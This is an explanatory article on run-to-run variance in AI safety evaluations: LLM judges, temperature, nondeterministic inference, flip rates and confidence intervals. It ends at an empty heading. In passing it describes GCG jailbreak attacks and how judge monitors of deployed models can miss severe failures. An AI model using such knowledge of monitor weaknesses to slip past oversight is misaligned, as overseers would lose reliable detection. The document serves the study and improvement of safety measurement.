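# Run-to-run variance in the tools that measure AI safety

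## Safety scores, the tools that produce them, and where randomness enters

Evidence about an AI system's safety often comes as a percentage. A developer might report that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, shows a harmful behaviour in 10% of tests. To get that number, someone has to choose the tests, run the model on them and decide which answers count as harmful. Software now does most of this work, and much of that software uses language models, which produce text partly at random. Run-to-run variance is how much the result changes when someone repeats the whole measurement with the same software, settings and model.

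Researchers seldom report run-to-run variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 research papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

### The chain behind a 10% result

The target is the AI system under test, and the instrument is the whole tool that turns the target's behaviour or internal workings into a safety result. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an evaluation consists of a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each one, and a scorer that grades the answers.

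Automated auditing tools have more components. In Petri, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic, short texts called seed instructions describe the scenarios. An auditor, which is a language model, talks to the target model, makes up tools for it to use and simulates their results. A judge, also a language model, then scores each transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic's Bloom tool writes its own scenarios. Its main result is the percentage of test conversations that the judge scores at 7 out of 10 or higher for the behaviour being tested.

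Most of the randomness in this chain comes from how language models generate text. A model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are; at zero, the model should always take the most likely token. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so determines the draws. It is unrelated to Petri's seed instructions.

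| Step | What happens | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A person or a model writes the test situations, or someone takes a subset of a larger collection | Yes: which scenarios end up in the test, and their wording if a model writes them |
| Auditor or attacker | A program converses with the target, or searches for a prompt that defeats its safeguards | Yes, at each message or search step |
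| Target | The system under test answers | Yes, at each token |
| Judge | A language model reads the transcript and scores it | Yes, whenever it generates a verdict |
| Threshold | A fixed rule turns the score into harmful or not harmful | No, but a score that wavers between 6 and 7 becomes a verdict that wavers too |

Each random draw affects the ones after it. An auditor's second message depends on the target's first answer, so two audits that begin with the same scenario can become quite different conversations.

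Some tools, such as probes, don't use a judge. A probe is a small classifier that reads the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and flags a property such as deception. Randomness enters when the probe is trained. The same trained probe then scores every transcript, so any quirk from its training affects all the scores.

### What can move a score

Suppose a second laboratory tests the same model and gets 14%. The scores may differ because the model answered differently, the tool made different random choices, or the laboratories set up the tool differently, and both scores could still be wrong.

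In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied randomness in the target model's answers. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, which produced 70,080 answers. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if its five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0, 12.7% at 0.3, 17.2% at 0.7 and 23.6% at 1. The other three models had flip rates between 12.6% and 22.8% at temperature 1.

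These rates can rise but not fall as the number of attempts grows, so they overstate the chance that one repeat would disagree with one original. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, a single answer at temperature 1 matched the majority label of all five answers for 90.3% of prompts. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that requests for copyrighted text accounted for much of the instability, while the model's responses to the 15 self-harm prompts hardly varied.

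A judge labelled all these answers, so some of the flips may come from the judge rather than the model. Larsen checked this using prompts for which all five answers at temperature 0 matched exactly, so any disagreement among their labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The number could be higher, because the check works only where the answers match exactly.

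Testing at temperature 0 to remove the target's randomness also changes the behaviour being measured, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the tester wants to study temperature 0 itself. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a single word, and that answer is harmful three times in ten at the temperature its users get. At temperature 0 the model should always give the more likely, harmless answer, so the prompt looks perfectly safe. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, raise the same objection to tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Most of these tests use the equivalent of temperature 0, which ordinary users do not.

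To measure a tool's own random variation, a tester keeps the target's answers fixed and reruns only the tool. This can mean sending one set of saved transcripts to the judge several times, or retraining a probe with a new seed and applying it to the same data. The tool has to actually run again each time. When Anand first tried to measure judge noise, a server between the researcher and the models returned exact copies of stored replies for 99.8% of the repeat calls. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

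Configuration sensitivity is how much a result changes when someone alters a setting. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tried several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, varying the chat template, the filtering of candidate tokens and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate, the share of attacks counted as successful, ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They list one rate per set-up, and GCG samples its candidates at random, so run-to-run variation may explain part of the spread. Only repeated runs of each set-up could separate that variation from the effect of the settings.

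The choice of judge model often affects a safety score more than any other setting. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing recommends averaging over several judges or reporting the effect of the choice of judge next to the score.

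Systematic error, or bias, is error in one direction that repeating the test does not remove. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer whose readings agree perfectly with each other but are all two degrees too high.

A judge that makes mistakes usually biases the score, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. They write about correct and incorrect answers, but it carries over directly to harmful and harmless ones. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, a the probability that the judge flags a harmful answer, and b the probability that it flags a harmless one by mistake. On average the judge flags a share of

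aθ + b(1 − θ).

If the true rate of harmful answers is 10%, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the measured rate is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one here, so even a low false alarm rate raises the score substantially. When harmful answers are common, missed cases matter more and the score is too low. Running more tests would reduce the random variation around 13.5% without moving the score toward 10%.

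Some judges make much larger errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human-verified labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial safety tests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, and their mistakes inflated the attack success rates.

If people label a sample by hand, they can estimate a and b and solve the formula for θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this correction can go wrong when a judge's error rates differ between targets. On one set of biology questions, the gap between a and b (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 when a judge graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. In the same case study, reusing error rates estimated on one model for the other produced a confident result in the wrong direction.

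Random error can also turn into bias. Some automated attacks try many prompts and stop at the first answer that the judge marks as harmful. Beyer and colleagues point out that each additional try gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer. If each try had an independent 2% chance of this error, an attack with up to 60 tries would record a false success about 70% of the time, even against a target that never gives harmful answers.

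### Item noise, call noise and run noise

Random variation reaches an average score in three ways, and the cure for each is different.

Item noise comes from testing only a finite sample of prompts or scenarios. Another equally good sample would have contained more or fewer items that the target fails. Call noise arises separately for each item, as when a judge gives different verdicts on the same transcript or the target gives different answers to the same prompt. Run noise shifts all the items in a run together. For example, a probe that came out of training slightly too sensitive will raise the score of every transcript it evaluates.

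Each single score is then the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the run and a remainder that is new at every call. If these parts vary independently, their variances add. In the simple design in which all runs use the same n items, the variance of the average score is

s_item²/n + s_call²/(nK) + s_run²/R

where s_item, s_call and s_run are the standard deviations of the three kinds of noise, K is the total number of calls per item over all runs, and R is the number of independent runs.

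Item noise falls as the number of items grows, because hard and easy items increasingly balance out. Rerunning the same items does not reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises studies that rerun one set of questions and report the spread as their only measure of noise, since that spread contains no item noise. Whether this omission matters depends on the claim. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about how a model behaves in general is of the second kind, so its interval has to include item noise.

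The call term falls with more items and with more calls per item, because each call's error is independent. The benefit of extra calls per item shrinks quickly. In a case Miller works through, scores are 0 or 1 and the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Two answers per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the item noise remains. The call term covers only the parts of the chain that the tester repeats. If the judge rereads saved transcripts, for example, the randomness in the target's original answers counts as item noise.

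The run term does not depend on n, because all the items in a run share the same shift and averaging them does not remove it. A larger test only measures the shifted value more precisely. If s_run is three percentage points and there is one run, the standard deviation of the average stays above three points however many items the test has, and more runs are needed to bring it below that.

The choice of judge has the same mathematical form, although it is a setting and not a random draw between identical runs. Anand's formula includes a term for the tendency of particular judges to favour particular systems, which shrinks with more judges but not with more questions. Anand measured reliability as the share of score variance that reflects real differences between systems, with 0.8 as the usual standard. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, reliability with a single judge drawn from six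 current models could not exceed 0.798, however many questions were used. On three other question sets, one judge was enough to pass 0.8.

Leaving out a shared source of error matters more as a test grows. In Messing's simulations, intervals that left out variance from the choice of prompt and judge contained the true value less often as the number of items rose, because the intervals narrowed while the shared error stayed the same size.

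### Standard error, confidence interval and bootstrap

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the test with fresh items. If we ignore run noise for now, the standard error for a share p of n yes-or-no results is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the earlier 10% result, with 10 harmful answers in 100 tests, it is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or three percentage points.

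A confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The common method takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 4.1% to 15.9% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and 100 values are rather few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that at 100 items the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The alternatives they recommend include the Wilson interval, a formula made for proportions, which gives 5.5% to 17.4%.

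The difference matters most when a model passes every test. If none of 100 answers is harmful, the common formula gives a standard error of zero and a zero-width interval, as if the model's true rate of harmful answers were known to be zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. A computer draws 100 entries from the list of 100 results with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the share of harmful answers. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the computed shares form the interval, here about 5% to 16%. Miller considers the method unnecessary for a plain average, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it has the same weakness on small samples as the common recipe. It is useful when the score is more complicated than an average or when the data have layers.

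When the data have layers, the computer has to resample the same units that the tester sampled. Fiedler, for instance, resamples the test items separately from the human-labelled items used to correct the judge. If a judge scored each of 100 transcripts five times, the units are the 100 transcripts, each kept with its five scores. Treating the 500 scores as independent would make the interval too narrow. Measuring run noise requires resampling from several runs, because all the results of a single run carry the same shift and resampling them can't show how large it is.

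## A government test harness whose grader changes its verdicts

In September 2025 Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) released aisev, an open-source test harness, which is a program that sends prompts to the AI system being tested, collects the answers and passes them to a judge. AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026) lists the ten criteria behind its tests, which include control of toxic output, fairness, privacy and robustness. Experts interviewed by the task force wanted companies to be able to use the results as evidence of due diligence. For the results to serve that purpose, a second run should give the same verdicts as the first.

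Tamba (2026) found in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that aisev's code sets neither a temperature nor a seed when it calls the judge model, so the model's provider applies its default temperature of 1.0 without warning. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts changed on items near the boundary between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item, close to an even split between passes and fails.

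This omission is easy to make. Larsen also left the temperature unset for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in the refusal study, so it ran at 1.0 too.

Setting the judge's temperature to 0 made flipped verdicts rarer but did not eliminate them in Tamba's test of 690 calls, which used judges from two providers and three model tiers under five sampling configurations. The strictest configuration set top_k to 1, which discards every candidate token except the most likely one. Even then, one or two of seven borderline items received different verdicts on different calls.

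### How temperature affects a borderline verdict

Suppose the judge's verdict is a single token, "pass" or "fail". The model computes a score for each token, and d is the score for "pass" minus the score for "fail". At temperature T, the chance of a fail is

1 / (1 + e^(d/T)).

At temperature 1, a lead of d = 5 for "pass" leaves a 0.7% chance of a fail, a lead of 2 leaves 12%, and a lead of 0.1 leaves 47.5%. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of a fail approaches zero for any positive d, so a transcript that barely passes gets the same verdict as one that passes easily. The verdict can then flip only if d changes sign between calls.

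Two other studies measured how much a lower temperature helps. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge gave 30 responses numerical scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. A response's five scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average of the five scores still ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 with their true levels. The responses were fairly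 easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

Setting the temperature to 0 is less of a problem for a judge than for a target, because the test doesn't measure the judge's behaviour. But it hides how close a verdict was. Twenty passes at temperature 0 could come from a lead of 5 or 0.1, and repeated calls at temperature 1 would tell the two apart.

### What seven borderline items can show

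Tamba's seven items show that flips occur, but not how common they are in a full aisev run, because all seven lie near the boundary, where flips are most likely. Larsen's judge, also at temperature 1, seldom gave mixed labels to identical answers. Flip rates across large benchmarks are a separate question, which *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studies for leaderboards.

The practical effect depends on how people use the verdicts. If seven items in a 200-item test are coin flips and the other 193 never change, the number of passes has a standard deviation of √(7 × 0.25) = 1.3, or about 0.7 percentage points of the total score, which hardly matters for most purposes. But if a company releases a model only when every item passes, a single coin-flip item reduces an otherwise certain release to a 50% chance.

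A count of unstable items can also be too low. If an item fails one time in 20 on average, 20 calls will all return a pass about 36% of the time, and the item will look stable.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The variation at temperature 0 begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) gives 0 because the computer rounds −10^16 + 1 to −10^16. Language models usually run in formats with far fewer digits. One common format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three.

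Rounding alone would do no harm if the computer always added in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the popular explanation for changes in order, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong for language models answering requests. The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

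To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, the software can give each core a complete sum to compute. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum among several cores and add the pieces at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. Users can't see the other requests on the server, so the change looks random to them.

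Another possible cause is expert routing. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the server limits how many tokens one expert may take from a batch, other people's requests in that batch could affect which experts process a given token. Whether this happens depends on how the server handles routing.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. That token then becomes part of the model's input, so everything after it can change.

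Thinking Machines Lab showed this by asking Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict has many points where its text can branch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and affect its accuracy. Changing the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version was enough to cause this at temperature 0.

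### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds in a fixed order, however many requests arrive together. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so the identical answers mean that expert routing added no randomness of its own in this test.

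With a fixed order, the server loses some of the speed it gained by adapting to its load. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention operation cut this to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the standard software's time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon adopted and extended the method.

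Only the server's operator can install this fix, so it doesn't help a tester who uses a judge through a commercial service. Results can still change when the operator switches to a different GPU or software version. If the judge barely favours "pass" for a transcript, the fix makes the transcript pass every time on that server, without making the judge favour "pass" any more strongly.

### Judges on shared servers

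*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how much judges vary on ordinary commercial servers, although its judges assessed arithmetic solutions and not safety. Zhu and Zhang wanted to find out if a model could predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered the work, fixing their criteria in writing before collecting the data. The judge had to pass a stability check first, and it failed in both campaigns, so they never got to the original question.

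In the first campaign, the judge, a Qwen model at temperature 0, estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements, the estimates typically changed by less than 0.01. But the ranking of the four solutions changed substantially, and the median rank correlation between the original and the repeat was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

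The rankings were unstable because, for about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, and the judge gave them almost equal probabilities. The median gap between the two closest solutions was about 3 in 10 billion, so a tiny disturbance could reverse their order. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to a flaw in their own test design and note that judges comparing clearly different answers need not be so unstable.

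In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and resent them unchanged at least 24 hours later. The complete ranking matched in 78 cases, short of the required 99. The top choice matched in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairs of solutions kept their order. Complete rankings matched much less often because each contains 45 pairs and a single swap counts as a mismatch. A pass-or-fail verdict is closer to a single comparison than to a complete ranking, so the 78% figure is a poor guide to how often such verdicts would flip.

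In a follow-up, Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the mismatches didn't come from changes overnight. Five more days of runs gave almost the same result.

They then tried four providers and ran an open model on their own server with batch-invariant software. The table shows how often two runs gave the same complete ranking of ten. The figures for the providers are medians for runs on the same day.

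| Where the judge ran | Identical rankings |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1) | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| Own server, batch-invariant, otherwise idle | 98.7% |
| Own server, batch-invariant, with eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

Only the last two rows share a model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the server. The figures for the researchers' own server leave out malformed replies. Counting those replies as disagreements lowers the figures to 92.8% and 83.0%.

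The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the work of Thinking Machines Lab, since batch-invariant software should make the load irrelevant. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one type of GPU, and they don't identify what went wrong. Still, their result means that switching on a batch-invariant mode doesn't guarantee a deterministic judge. To check, a laboratory has to send repeated requests while the server is busy and compare the replies. Load produced about as much instability in this test as Zhu and Zhang saw at the commercial providers, but that doesn't prove load is the cause there.

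Customers of those providers have little other information. Some providers return a "fingerprint" that identifies the version of the system behind each reply. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed the same throughout, but its rankings still changed. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 different values in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

### When the temperature setting is gone

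Testers can no longer set some judges to temperature 0. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. The guide adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, the service, which passes requests on to many providers, ignores the temperature setting rather than returning an error that would alert the tester. A harness that calls Claude through OpenRouter could therefore log a temperature of 0 while the judge ran at the default.

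Newer models also reason more before they answer. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users can't turn off that model's thinking, so a judge built on it can reason before giving a verdict, and that reasoning may differ from call to call.

Testers can still call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This works well when the judge gives one verdict much more often than the other. If a single call has a 10% chance of giving the less likely verdict, the majority of five independent calls gives that verdict 0.9% of the time. If the chance is 30%, taking the majority of five reduces it to 16%, and if it is 50%, it stays at 50% however many calls the tester makes.

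Zhu and Zhang simulated the effect of averaging rankings. Two single rankings from their Qwen judge matched about 80% of the time, while two averages of five rankings each would match about 98% of the time. Checking a judge with repeated requests can be cheap. Their 100 requests cost about 0.30 yuan, or a few US cents.

AISI Japan's task force proposes a different kind of repetition, in which several judge models assess the same answer. Unlike repeated calls to a single judge, this can also reduce the effect of any one model's bias. But if two judges disagree after one call each, the tester needs to call each judge several times to tell whether they differ consistently or one of them changed its verdict by chance.

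Tamba recommends that harnesses report, next to the safety score, how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same answer. This would also reveal the items on which its verdicts split about evenly. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which studied judges that pick the safer of two answers, argues that a changed vote at temperature 0 may simply mean that the judge rates the two about equally safe. In a pass-or-fail test, an even split likewise marks an answer that the judge can't clearly pass or fail, and a person can then read it and decide.

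## Re-running a fixed judge: single verdicts change, averages mostly hold

The largest studies of how often a judge changes its verdict at temperature 0 use general benchmarks, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. Less evidence comes from safety tests, where the judge usually decides whether a single transcript is safe.

### Ten identical runs on general benchmarks

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Krishna Ayyagari of Google ran four judges at temperature 0 on stored answers from ten models: Gemini 2.5 Pro (the main judge), Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), each judge compared each model's answer with a fixed reference model's and returned a win, a loss or a tie. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10. Ayyagari ran each benchmark ten times, but Sonnet 4.6 did not complete AlpacaEval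 2.

Ten runs form 45 pairs, and Ayyagari's flip rate for an item is the share of those pairs in which the verdicts differ. If a judge returns seven wins and three losses, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 47%. The average flip rate over all items estimates the chance that a second run contradicts the first on a random item.

For Gemini this average was 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons, so all the disagreement came from the other 12.5%, where about 40% of run pairs disagreed. Only a quarter of these unstable comparisons split 9 to 1, and half split 7 to 3 or more evenly.

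Across the four judges, flip rates on these two benchmarks ranged from 0.13% (Haiku on Arena-Hard) to 9.7% (Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2). On items where a judge's verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge. The judges therefore differed mainly in how many items had verdicts that changed.

All these rates are minimums, because Ayyagari did not stop the cloud platform from returning stored replies, which also misled Anand at first. Some of Haiku's consistency could come from these stored replies.

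### What the flips do to a ranking

Every judge put the same model first in all ten runs, and no model's overall win or loss against the reference model changed. Below first place, some judges' rankings changed more than others'. The table shows how often the set of models in the top three or top five differed between two runs on Arena-Hard. The ranges reflect different ways of breaking exact ties.

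| Judge | Flip rate | Top three changed | Top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 0% | 53% |

The flip rate poorly predicts how stable the ranking is. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 flipped about equally often, yet only Sonnet's top sets changed. Haiku almost never flipped, but it gave two models such close scores that a few flips could swap fifth and sixth place.

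A new set of prompts would disturb the ranking more than a rerun of the judge. Ayyagari bootstrapped the prompts, drawing one judge run for each, and checked whether the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models stayed ahead in at least 95% of the resamples. With Gemini as judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs failed this test. Six still failed when Ayyagari averaged each prompt's ten verdicts, which removes most of the judge's noise. With the prompts fixed and only the judge varying, three failed. In each of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding judge noise to prompt sampling made at most one more pair fail.

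The flip rate explains much of why averages hold. If a judge returns "win" with probability p on some item, the variance of its verdict is p(1 − p), and two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance from the judge is therefore half the flip rate, or about 0.025 for Gemini on Arena-Hard, leaving ties aside. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the total variance of one result is 0.25, so the judge accounts for about a tenth of it. Over 500 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is 2.2 percentage points with one run of the judge and 2.1 with ten.

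### How opposite flips cancel

A judge's verdicts can change much more often when the two answers are close in quality. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. Yorke chose these models because their published comparison was close to 50%. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win, a loss or a tie.

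Three runs with the standard instructions, all on the same day and at temperature 0, gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Yet between pairs of these runs, the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts on average.

Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini. If a pass-or-fail test with 500 items changed in the same way, with 56 items going from fail to pass and 49 from pass to fail, the number of passes would rise by 7, or 1.4 percentage points, although 21% of the verdicts had changed. If all 105 had changed in the same direction, the score would have moved by 21 percentage points.

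If the judge is unchanged, the two runs are interchangeable, so a flip is equally likely in either direction and flips should roughly cancel. With m independent flips, the typical imbalance between the two directions is about √m. For 105 flips that is about 10 items, or 2 points on a 500-item test. A 5,000-item test with the same flip rate would have 1,050 flips and an imbalance of about 32 items, or 0.6 points, so its score would be steadier even though the same share of verdicts change. If a score moves by much more than the typical imbalance, the cause is probably something other than chance, such as a new version of the judge model.

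Small changes in score can still change a model's rank when scores are close. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in Yorke's three runs, because several models scored within about two points of each other.

The flip rate in Yorke's study is about four times the rate for Gemini in Ayyagari's. One likely reason is that the two models Yorke compared were closely matched. Another is that each outcome combines two calls, one in each order, and a tie in one order with a slight preference in the other counts as a win. When Yorke counted those cases as ties, the rate fell only to 19.3%.

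The format of the judge's answer may matter more. When Yorke told the judge to return only a verdict, without reasoning first, reruns changed between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes. This fits the earlier point that written reasoning gives small differences more chances to grow. But the shorter instructions also changed the results. With the standard criteria, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the total score fell by 4.1 points.

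### Flip rates on safety transcripts

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured flips in a safety task. Each judge received a written safety policy and a transcript of an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools), and labelled the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. They ran each judge three times on every transcript at temperature 0. The flip rate is again the share of run pairs that disagree.

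| Judge | Transcripts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% |

These rates are similar to Ayyagari's, and Haiku is again the most stable judge. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the group, was about as unstable as the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many transcripts whose human labels depend on how strict the standard is. Such transcripts make up half of their sample from one benchmark but only about a tenth of the full benchmark, so flip rates there could be different.

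The reruns also helped them interpret a test of configuration sensitivity, by showing that rewording the policy affected Gemini 3 Flash more than GPT-5.4-mini. When they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, the two judges changed similar shares of their verdicts, about 9% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when nothing had been reworded, so the new wording added only about one percentage point, compared with 7.6 points for Gemini.

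A flip rate of 5% matters more when failures are rare. If 10% of transcripts are unsafe, the total variance of one verdict is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The judge's noise contributes 0.025 of this, or 28%, compared with 10% when verdicts are evenly split. On 500 transcripts, the unsafe rate would have a total standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, and the judge's noise alone would have one of 0.7.

Measurements on another safety benchmark suggest that average scores can be very stable. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models with three-turn conversations about images, in which a harmful intention may emerge gradually. GPT-5-mini scores the answers from 1 to 5 for safety awareness and for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues had it score the same set of outputs from five models three times. The standard deviations of the average scores across these runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.066,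 and most were below 0.03.

The differences between models were usually much larger than the judge's noise. In one of the two types of conversation, average safety awareness ranged from about 2.0 to 4.2. But in the other, two models scored 2.49 and 2.48, a gap no larger than the noise.

Liu and colleagues report only averages, which are a poor guide to how much single scores vary between runs. If a judge's score for each conversation had a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the average over 1,000 conversations would still have a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

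### Uses that depend on single verdicts

Changes in verdicts that cancel out in an average still matter when people act on individual verdicts. Yorke's examples are labels used for training, responses flagged for safety review, and release decisions.

A developer who monitors a deployed model may have a judge scan the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for human review. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include five severe failures, and the judge has a 70% chance of flagging each one per call. A run would flag 3.5 of them on average, and all five only 17% of the time. Two runs would flag different sets of severe failures 93% of the time. These differences would barely change the overall rate of flagged transcripts, because the five failures are only 0.05% of the total.

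For this purpose, sending on every transcript flagged in any of several calls works better than taking a majority vote. With three independent calls, the chance of catching each severe failure rises from 70% to 97%. Reviewers also get more false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000 on each call, they get about 30 of these instead of 10.

When a developer uses a judge's verdicts as training labels to teach another model which answers are safe, a 5% flip rate means that labelling 100,000 answers again would change about 5,000 labels. Most of the changes would affect borderline answers, where the developer may most want consistent labels.

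If a release gate requires every item to pass, one unstable verdict can decide the outcome. A gate based on an average is more stable, unless the average is close to the threshold.

### How many calls a single verdict needs

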